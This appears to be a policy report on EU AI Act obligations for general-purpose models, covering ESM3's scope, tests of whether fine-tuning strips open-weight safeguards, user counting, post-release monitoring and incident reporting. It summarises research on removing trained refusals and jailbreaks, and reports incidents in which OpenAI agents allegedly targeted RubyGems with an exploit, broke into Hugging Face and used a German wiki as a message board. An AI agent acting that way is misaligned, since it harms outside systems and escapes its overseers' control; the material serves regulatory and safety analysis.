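Even a valid exemption applies only to the Code. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, with no exception for weaker ones. Stolen weights might also help an attacker find weaknesses in the provider's live service, even if a better model is available elsewhere.

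### ESM3 and models outside the rules

All of these duties apply only if the model is general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement leaves out some biological models that could help someone make a weapon. ESM3, from EvolutionaryScale, works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. A user supplies part of this information and the model predicts the rest, which makes it useful for designing new proteins.

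EvolutionaryScale lets anyone download the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but offers the 7 billion and 98 billion parameter versions only through an interface with safety filters. If the Act does not cover ESM3, Article 55 does not require the company to keep that restriction.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that their seven-step model simplifies practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access. They also cite researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real risk.

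The legal argument that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model depends mainly on the language requirement in the Commission's guidelines, because ESM3 generates proteins instead of human language. The guidelines also give models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the scope. The Act itself is less clear, because it does not define "significant generality", and recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general.

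The downloadable version may fail the compute criterion as well. Qureshi and colleagues state that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but this does not fit its size. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the usual formula gives

6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^21,

which is about a fifteenth of the guidelines' threshold of 10^23. Their figure is much more plausible for the 98-billion-parameter version.

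As the quickest remedy, they propose that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3 as having systemic risk. Annex XIII partly supports this, because it lists biological sequences among the input and output types to consider. They would also like the Commission to revise its guidelines, and suggest that lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to have systemic risk. Any of these changes could require the provider to assess whether the larger versions should remain available only through an interface, but people who have already downloaded the smallest version would keep their copies.

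## Testing whether safeguards can be removed

Before publishing its model's weights, the California laboratory needs to know what the model could do for someone who wants to remove its safeguards, which it can find out by trying to remove them itself.

### Where safeguards sit

Developers put safeguards in four places, and these differ greatly in what happens once someone else holds the weights.

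| Safeguard | How it works | Once someone else holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The developer leaves out dangerous material, so the model never learns it | Stays, until someone teaches the model the missing material or supplies it in a prompt |
| Trained behaviour | The developer trains the model to refuse, or to suppress what it knows | Stays in the copy, but a little fine-tuning can usually undo it |
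| Filters around the model | Separate software checks requests and answers | Gone, because the new holder need not run the software |
| Account controls | The provider checks identities, limits use and bans people | Gone, because there is no account |

Trained behaviour is fragile because the training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves that knowledge in the weights. "Unlearning" methods, which try to suppress the knowledge itself after training, are also fragile. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that attackers can consistently undo even the best of these methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps (small updates to the weights). They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can defeat any safeguard, so a developer can at most increase the resources needed to remove it.

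Making safeguards expensive to remove protects less than it seems to, because only one person has to pay. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and anyone can download a posted copy. A removal cost of €10,000 would deter most criminals from doing the work themselves, but they could still use a model that someone else had paid to modify and then shared.

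### What the Code requires

Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (tricking a model with clever prompts). Appendix 3.3, which covers the testing, calls for providers to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, how far people can circumvent, deactivate or subvert them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

The more the release decision relies on the safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. If the laboratory argues that its model is safe because it refuses to write malicious software, the laboratory has to try hard to remove those refusals. Lighter testing is enough if the model would be acceptable without any refusals.

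Testers need suitable access, which under Appendix 3.4 includes the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that complies with every request, if one exists. Measure 3.5 extends similar access to independent evaluators after release, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

The Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited, but Samwald and colleagues do not specify which result should decide whether the model is released. The safety margin has to allow for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", which suggests that a provider may count its safeguards if it discounts them for the chance that they fail. The provider should give no credit to a filter that nobody has to run.

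### Two ways to justify a release

The laboratory can show that its safeguards hold, or it can assume they are gone and judge the release on the unprotected model.

Relying on safeguards is defensible for a hosted model because attackers can only send requests, and the provider can watch for new attacks, repair its filters and close accounts. It is less defensible if customers can fine-tune the model, since their training may weaken its refusals, although the filters and account controls remain. The provider must also keep the weights secure, because anyone who stole them would have the same freedom as someone who downloaded openly released weights.

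The provider of a downloadable model should normally assume that users will remove its refusals and filters. It could count a safeguard built into the weights as reducing risk, but only after testing it against attackers with realistic budgets, skills and data, and allowing a margin for better attacks in later years.

Evaluating the model without its safeguards means the provider doesn't have to show how well refusals will last, and the provider can use the same approach for a hosted model if the result is acceptable. But the reliability of the result depends on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities. Training away the refusals is the minimum, since an attacker may also teach the model new skills or connect it to better tools. Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning as one way for testers to match what such misusers could do.

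### How well trained refusals hold

By 2024, researchers had shown that training a model on a few harmful examples could be enough to remove its refusals. Developers have since proposed dozens of defences but have tested them in different ways, so their claims are hard to compare.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine tampering attacks. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with published defences. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

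Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst result by 0.12 but badly damaged the model even before any attack. The defended model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

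Defences looked much better against a weak attack than against a strong one, so a laboratory that ran only the weak test would have reported a success. When only 2% of the training examples in a short attack were harmful, the Booster defence cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, both of the defences that Hossain and colleagues had specially tuned still left scores of at least 0.82.

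Tests can also exaggerate the danger. When Hossain and colleagues maximised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness without protecting its abilities, its score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with any request but may lack the ability to help, so testers have to measure capability as well as compliance.

Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals too. The undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The Lyon company could therefore unintentionally make the laboratory's model less safe by fine-tuning it on IT manuals. The laboratory can foresee this and measure it with an ordinary data set.

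A newer defence, PATCHER, trains a model against much longer simulated attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a loop with two stages. The developer first runs a simulated attack and records how far it moves the weights. The developer then trains the model to give safe answers even with that shift added. If θ stands for the weights and δ for the shift, this second stage minimises

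α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ),

where L measures how badly the model predicts safe answers and α sets the balance between the attacked and the normal model. Using the same shift for many updates keeps the cost down.

PATCHER's main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on one set of harmful examples, the model complied with 18% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 56% for a model that had only ordinary safety training. With a second set, the figures were 71% and 76%. The paper's headline reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% all come from the first set. Since an attacker can choose the examples, the 71% figure is the better guide for a release decision.

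Casper and colleagues found a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred training steps. A provider that wants to rely on a new defence should therefore have someone else try to break it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

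If the training data was filtered, an attacker cannot use fine-tuning to bring back knowledge that the model never had, and has to teach it instead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much harder this makes an attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the data and others on filtered versions.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter first searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology, and more than 90% of documents passed immediately. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, they used a small language model to re-examine the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. This two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and they saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

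They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still did poorly on questions about these threats and resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated a post-training defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

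The attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, far below the one-third of training compute at which someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider. It took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. An attacker who could afford this much fine-tuning could easily afford ten times more.

O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker may be obtaining suitable text. The data sets and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. They do not know how closely the effort spent on this material relates to an attack's success. If someone published a suitable collection, much of this obstacle would disappear.

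An attacker can also give the model the missing information in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. They point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. This is more reassuring for single facts than for long projects, because nobody seems to have tested how a large model that lacks the knowledge but has a search tool compares with one that has the knowledge.

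The evidence is also narrow. The models were small, were not trained as chat assistants, and answered multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, after finding that picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time on the original test. They acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

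Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as more effective for broad fields than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any particular knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking skills, which overlap heavily with defenders' skills. The case for filtering is therefore strongest for biological weapons among the four risks that every signatory must assess, and there is little support for relying on it against the other three, which are cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control.

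Even in biology, lightly filtering the training data may have no effect on a model's capabilities. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology data sets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The remaining material may still have been enough to learn from. A provider that reports having "filtered" its data should therefore show which capabilities the model lost and how much fine-tuning it takes to restore them.

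Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen data filtering by alternating ordinary training on the filtered data with updates that made the model worse at an unwanted subject, using medical knowledge as a test case. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone. The trade-off between resisting this retraining and keeping other knowledge improved in larger models.

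Another method steers unwanted knowledge into one part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. In the tests reported in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), this removed more biology knowledge than filtering the training data did, for the same level of general ability.

Filtering may become more effective as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger ones. Models in the systemic-risk class can be hundreds of times larger, so a provider would have to repeat the tests on its own model before relying on this result.

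### Assuming the safeguards are gone

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss with its safeguards removed. It assumed an attacker with expert staff, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it further on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

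A released model's test score can understate the capability an attacker could get from it. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above OpenAI's baseline for human experts.

On other biology tests, the model stayed well below experts, particularly at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the model with a browser performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528.

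Removing refusals barely changed the hacking results because the original model had never refused these exercises. Most failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. Without hints, the model solved none of the simulated networks. OpenAI estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. That many attempts might be practical when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

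This was a demanding test by the standards of the time, and Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. But the training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and OpenAI did not try restoring the biology documents it had filtered out. OpenAI also did not give rival open models the same additional training, which made them look weaker than they could be and so probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

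OpenAI could accept the release of gpt-oss because the model's capabilities were limited, not because of its refusals, so that conclusion applies only to gpt-oss. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. A laboratory that repeats the test on a stronger model may find that the model is acceptable to release only with its safeguards in place.

### A decision that depends on the safeguards

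Suppose the California laboratory is in that position with its new model. Alongside its capability tiers, it has set a limit of €20 million a year on the expected damage from cyberattacks beyond what attackers could do with existing models. As a safety margin, it doubles every estimate before comparing it with the limit. All the figures are invented.

The laboratory expects 1,000 serious attempts a year to use the model in an attack. Without safeguards, 2% would succeed, each causing €5 million of damage. Its tests suggest that refusals, filters and account checks together stop 95% of attempts on the hosted service.

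| | Hosted, with safeguards | Downloadable, without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 50 | 1,000 |
| Successful attacks, at 2% | 1 | 20 |
| Expected damage | €5 million | €100 million |
| Doubled for the safety margin | €10 million | €200 million |
| Within the €20 million limit? | Yes | No |

The hosted release passes, and the same figures determine how effective its safeguards must be. If a share s of attempts succeeds, the doubled estimate is s × €200 million, which stays within the limit as long as s is no more than 10%. The tests under Appendix 3.3 therefore have to support the claim that at least 90% of attempts fail, including attempts by skilled people who keep trying. The laboratory should state in its Model Report that its justification would no longer hold if more than 10% of attempts succeeded. If a new jailbreak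 raises the share to 30%, the estimate rises to €60 million, and the laboratory has to repair the filters or restrict the service.

If the laboratory publishes the weights, the filters and account checks disappear, and it should assume that refusals will too. The estimate is then ten times the limit. To pass, the model's success rate without refusals would have to fall from 2% to 0.2%, because

1,000 × 0.002 × €5 million × 2 = €20 million.

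In principle, filtering the training data could achieve this, but the laboratory would have to measure the success rate after a determined attempt to teach the model the missing skills. A reduction to 0.5% would still leave the estimate at €50 million. There is little evidence that filtering works for hacking, so the laboratory should keep this model on its own servers. It could still publish a weaker model that meets the 0.2% condition even when it refuses nothing.

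The hosted release also depends on nobody stealing the weights. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a thief takes them and posts them online at the start of the year, giving every attacker an unprotected copy. The expected damage becomes

0.95 × €5 million + 0.05 × €100 million = €9.75 million,

or €19.5 million with the margin, which is only just acceptable. At a 6% chance of theft it would be €21.4 million, and the laboratory would have to improve its security before offering the model even as a hosted service.

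## Counting users and monitoring use after release

The hosted release in the last example passed partly because the laboratory expected at most 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse its model. That number depends on how many people use the model and who they are. The laboratory can only guess at both before release, and afterwards it can count only the users it can see.

### Where user numbers enter the rules

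Entry 8 of the Code's deployment factors covers everyone who uses the model, including a clerk at the Turin hospital who uses it only through the Lyon company's assistant. The Code sets no threshold, so the provider has to estimate the number of users and work out how it affects each risk.

Under the Act, the Commission considers user numbers when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. Two of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concern users. One is the number of registered end users, for which the Annex sets no threshold. The other is the model's impact on the internal market, which the Commission must presume to be high once the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

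This presumption settles only one criterion. The Commission still has to consider the others, such as training compute and benchmark results, and lawyers disagree about whether reach alone can be enough. The wording also covers businesses that have access to the model but don't use it, so ten thousand firms that registered for a trial and never came back would meet the threshold. A firm that downloaded the weights without registering would apparently not count towards it.

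### Why the count is uncertain

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question or uploading a document. They exclude people who only read a model-written article, because counting them would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model.

Users are easiest to count on a provider's own website or app. The provider can count the registered users who send more than a set number of requests to a particular model in a month. Röttger and colleagues would set that number above one, to exclude people who try the model once, but low enough to include casual users. If the service doesn't require registration, the provider can count IP addresses instead, although one person may use several.

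An API account may belong to one researcher or to a bank that builds the model into an app with 6 million users, and the laboratory sees one customer in either case. Röttger and colleagues therefore expect user counts based on API accounts to be too low, sometimes by a lot.

Resellers can make the count too high. Suppose 6,000 European businesses have registered with the laboratory and 8,000 have registered for the same model through a cloud company. The sum is 14,000, but if 5,000 businesses are on both lists, the real number is 9,000, which is below the Annex XIII threshold of 10,000. The laboratory cannot know this unless the two companies compare their lists. Röttger and colleagues think double counting has a negligible effect overall. That is plausible for the totals in the millions that they have in mind, but near the threshold, double counting can determine whether a model appears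 to reach it.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated test that downloads a model every night adds 365 downloads a year and no users, while a company that downloads it once may use it to serve 2 million people. Public download counts also don't show which users are in the EU or when people stop using a model. Surveys are limited because most people don't know which model they are using, let alone which version.

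As a remedy, Röttger and colleagues propose that every sizeable company offering a model to users, including cloud companies and app makers, report its monthly user numbers to the authority, which would add them up for each model. The bank would then report its 6 million users itself. They expect this to involve hundreds of companies and leave open whether the Act allows the authority to demand such reports.

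The proposal excludes people who run a model privately, on the grounds that they are too few to affect a count in the millions. This makes sense for measuring political bias, but a criminal with a private copy may pose more risk than a million ordinary users.

User numbers also do not show which sectors use the model. Hacker and colleagues describe a "monoculture effect", in which hundreds of applications depend on one model and the same error spreads to hiring, lending and content moderation at once. A provider that counts only its total users would miss this risk, so it should also record which sectors they work in.

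### The count under the Digital Services Act

Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires routine user counts. Online search engines must publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU at least every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission can designate a service with at least 45 million recipients as a "very large" search engine, which brings extra duties.

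ChatGPT's search feature grew past that threshold within a year. *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, from The Decoder, gives OpenAI's figures as 11.2 million monthly EU users in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. The average for the next six months was 120.4 million. According to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026), OpenAI reported about 159 million in April 2026, and the Commission was still considering designation.

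The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, eleven months after the end of the first reporting period in which its user count exceeded the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. The latest user count, on OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, about four times the threshold.

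Even this number is not an answer to the question in entry 8 of the Code. It covers only search, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU. The number also counts users of a service, which may run on several models, while the AI Act applies to each model. OpenAI warns against using the figure for any purpose other than the DSA.

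The designation may still help with harms that the AI Act handles poorly. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to elections, minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights, so a slight political bias could fall under the DSA even if it is not a systemic risk under the AI Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unclear how far these duties extend to conversations without a web search, though they see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess.

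They also point out that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study these risks. The Code gives outside evaluators access to the model but not to records of how people use it. Neither law would help much with a model downloaded to a private computer, because there is no online service to designate and no operator with records to share.

### How reach changes the risk

Some harm is diffuse, meaning that every user has a small chance of suffering it. If the average harm per user is h and there are n users, the expected total is n × h, so ten times as many users means ten times as much expected harm.

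Other harm requires only one capable attacker. The Code calls this pattern "asymmetric impact" and lists it among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. If each user has a probability p of being an attacker who succeeds, the chance of at least one successful attacker follows the same formula as for copies of an agent:

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In an example with invented figures, one user in 1,000 delays medical treatment because of a wrong answer, and one in 10 million carries out a major attack.

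| Users | Expected number who delay treatment | Expected number of attackers | Chance of at least one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

Once an attack is nearly certain, limiting the number of users does little to prevent it. Cutting the number from 100 million to 50 million would halve the number of delayed treatments but leave the chance of an attack above 99%. To reduce that chance to about 1% with 100 million users, the laboratory would have to make success a thousand times less likely for each user, for example by reserving the most dangerous functions for vetted customers.

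The formula assumes that users succeed or fail independently of one another, but attackers share methods. Suppose nobody can carry out the attack without a particular jailbreak, which has a 10% chance of becoming public. If it does, one user in a million can succeed. The average chance of success per user is still one in 10 million. With 10 million users, the chance of at least one attack is about 10% instead of 63%, but if the jailbreak becomes public, the laboratory should expect about ten attackers at once.

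The formula also gives every user the same probability. People planning an attack look for a suitable model, so they may be among its first 10,000 users, in which case 0.1% is much too low. The next 10 million may be mostly students and office workers, who add fewer attackers than the formula predicts. A provider can improve the estimate by calculating it separately for groups such as anonymous accounts and verified companies.

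### What the Code requires providers to monitor

Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring from the time a model goes on the market until its provider retires it. The purpose is to find out whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Monitoring must cover the model's effects as well as its capabilities, tendencies and affordances.

Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, which a provider must take into account, though it does not have to adopt all of them. Some use the provider's own records, such as privacy-preserving analysis of requests and answers. Others rely on what people report through feedback, anonymous reporting channels or rewards for finding flaws. A provider can also search software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of how people use the model, which is one of the few options left once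 the weights are public.

A provider must always monitor its model inside its own products. If the laboratory sold a hospital assistant of its own, it would have to monitor the model there. For the Lyon company's assistant, the laboratory has to do only what is "appropriate", and the Code doesn't specify what that means for other companies' products.

Röttger and colleagues point out that diffuse harm comes from ordinary use, so finding it takes different methods from those used to find misuse. A filter designed to catch criminals will not detect a slight political slant across 10 million polite answers. To find such a slant, the provider could regularly put the same political questions to the versions people use and compare the answers over time.

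The eleven methods do not include counting users, although the Model Report must describe how people have used the model. A provider must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, but it can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. If a model grew from 10 million to 100 million users and nothing else changed, the provider could argue that it owed no six-monthly update. It would still have to update the report if that growth materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk, as it probably would in the illustration above.

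It is also unclear when a laboratory can stop monitoring a downloadable model. The Code's definition runs until the model is retired from "being made available on the market". A narrow reading could allow the laboratory to delete its download page and stop monitoring while thousands of copies remain in use. Since the Code says it should be interpreted in a way that serves its purpose, the better reading is that monitoring continues at least as long as other sites offer the model.

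Outside evaluators partly check the provider's own monitoring. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly.

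| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The first report describes what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and how the provider is responding. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require one. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must include a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm.

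Suppose a criminal uses the Lyon assistant to shut down the hospital's network on 1 March, and the shutdown falls into the two-day category. If the Lyon company tells the laboratory on 20 March, the report is due on 22 March, three weeks after the attack. If the criminal used a downloaded copy instead, the laboratory might never learn that its model was involved, in which case the two-day period would never start. Even if the police told the laboratory, it would have no record of the copy's inputs and outputs.

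Measure 9.1 is meant to shorten such delays. The laboratory must look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. It must also tell integrators, modifiers and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents to it or to the authorities.

It is still unclear in practice how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. On 18 September 2026, Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm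 the attempted exploit. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret the reporting duty narrowly, since it did report the more serious break-in at Hugging Face. Euractiv writes that OpenAI also failed to report an incident in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. This part of the evidence is doubtful, because a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters. The spokesperson would not say when, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

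The dispute over unreleased models extends to incident reporting. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the German think tank cep, argues that the reporting duty applies only to providers of models on the market, and so did not clearly cover a break-in by an unreleased one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The case for requiring a report is stronger here because some of the agents involved were copies of a model already on the market.

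### What providers and integrators tell each other

Article 53(1)(b) requires the laboratory to give integrators such as the Lyon company up-to-date documentation, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own obligations. This documentation includes the usage policies and technical requirements described earlier. It does not have to include everything in the Model Report, so the Lyon company may never see the laboratory's estimate of how often the model makes fraudulent payments when nobody is checking.

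Integrators have to tell model providers much less than model providers have to tell them. The Lyon company has no general duty under the Act to tell the laboratory how many customers it has or which tools it has connected. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, but not to the model's provider. The Code encourages agreements to share relevant information, but integrators have not signed the Code and can refuse.

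Measure 10.1 requires the laboratory to keep a detailed description of how its model is built into AI systems and to give it to the AI Office on request, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". The laboratory must keep this record for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

Taken alone, the awareness condition gives a provider a reason not to ask customers how they integrate its model, because it cannot record what it does not know. Other parts of the Code weaken this incentive by requiring the provider to explain its assumptions about integration in the Model Report and to carry out appropriate monitoring. The provider would struggle to defend its assumptions or its monitoring if it had avoided easy questions. A provider that sells API access to 50,000 companies cannot interview them all, but it could send each one a short form and talk to the hundred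 largest.

The laboratory can also use its contracts to require, for example, that large integrators report their monthly users, the types of tools they connect and whether a person approves payments, and that they report serious incidents within a day. Integrators would not have to share customers' names or conversations. They might still object if the laboratory sells a competing assistant, because the figures would show the laboratory how well their products are doing. The laboratory could ask for broad ranges instead of exact numbers, or have an independent company collect the figures.

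### What the provider can see by each route

The same hospital clerk is visible to the laboratory in very different ways depending on how she gets the model.

| | Provider's own interface | Integrator's product | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Active accounts, with some duplicates | One customer, unless the integrator reports its own users | Some downloads, but neither users nor copies |
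| What people do with the model | Requests and answers, if the provider keeps and examines them | Requests sent to its own servers, often without the user's identity or purpose | Only what people publish or investigators find |
| Tools and human oversight | Its own settings and those the customer chooses in the product | Some tools, but rarely who approves actions | Usually nothing |
| How it learns of an incident | Its own alerts and users' complaints | The integrator's report or unusual traffic | Police, media or researchers |

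If the integrator gets the model through a cloud company, the second column may look much more like the third.

A provider with access to the records may still not act on them. OpenAI's agents were running under its own control when they targeted RubyGems, yet the public learned of it from outside researchers. Staff also did not stop the evaluation in response to the alert before the Hugging Face break-in. A provider therefore needs people with the time and authority to investigate what it finds through monitoring, even on its own servers.

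After an open-weight release, most public evidence is about models rather than users. Researchers can count the altered copies that people post openly, but they cannot tell from a posted copy how many people run it. Someone who alters a model for a single attack also has no reason to post it.

The provider of a downloadable model can therefore estimate the risk only within a wide range. If it expects between 1 million and 50 million users, and still assumes one attacker in 10 million, the chance of at least one attack is anywhere from 9.5% to more than 99%. Monitoring after release is unlikely to narrow that range much, so the provider should base its decision on the upper end unless it has good evidence for a lower number.

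## How far a provider can answer for what others do

Many people would hold a provider responsible for harm from copies of its model, even if it cannot count those copies or see who runs them. Whether that is fair depends on whether "responsible" means having to foresee the harm, prevent it or pay for it, which are separate matters under EU law.

### Assessing, preventing and paying

If a criminal uses an altered copy of a California laboratory's model to shut down a Turin hospital's network, the laboratory may have had a duty to foresee such attacks and assess their risk, and it may have had a duty to prevent this one. It may also owe damages to the patients who missed treatment. It can have any one of these obligations without the others.

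The Code mainly requires providers to assess risks. Samwald and colleagues limit this duty to what is reasonably foreseeable, but they also want signatories to extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. The laboratory therefore cannot assume that it will always have as few integrators as it does today. Even if it assesses the risks perfectly, the attack may still happen, because an assessment does not stop an attacker.

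A duty to prevent harm makes sense only if the provider has some way to prevent it. A provider has several ways to prevent harm from a hosted model, but the only reliable one for a downloadable model is not to publish the weights. Measure 4.2 requires the provider to withhold them if the risk would be unacceptable.

Neither the Code nor the guidelines determine who is liable for harm. The European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law, and under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a court could treat a provider's failure to carry out an assessment as evidence of carelessness, which would weaken its position in a lawsuit.

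### Four tests of responsibility

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that when an AI model causes harm, the people and institutions behind the model should answer for it "each according to their knowledge, authority, and ability to intervene". Lawyers and economists would also ask whether a party could have foreseen the harm and whether that party could have prevented it more cheaply than anyone else.

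The Code already uses foreseeability as its test. The test has a long history in engineering. Singhal notes that, under the international standard on safety, designers should anticipate misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour. The test also prevents a provider from using someone else's wrongdoing as an excuse when that wrongdoing was predictable, and the removal of safeguards is among the most predictable forms of misuse.

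Almost everything is foreseeable for a general-purpose model if the description is vague enough. Someone will use any capable model for fraud, just as people use email for fraud. The foreseeability test is useful only when applied to a specific kind of act and to how much the model adds to it. An attack also looks more predictable once it has happened. The Model Report helps with this because it records what the provider expected before the release.

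Judging providers by what they could control seems fairer, because it is hard to blame people for things they could not influence. But control has to be judged at the last moment the provider had it, which for open weights is the decision to publish. Otherwise, a provider could reduce its responsibility by giving control away, and one that published its weights would answer for less than a more cautious competitor that kept its model behind a login.

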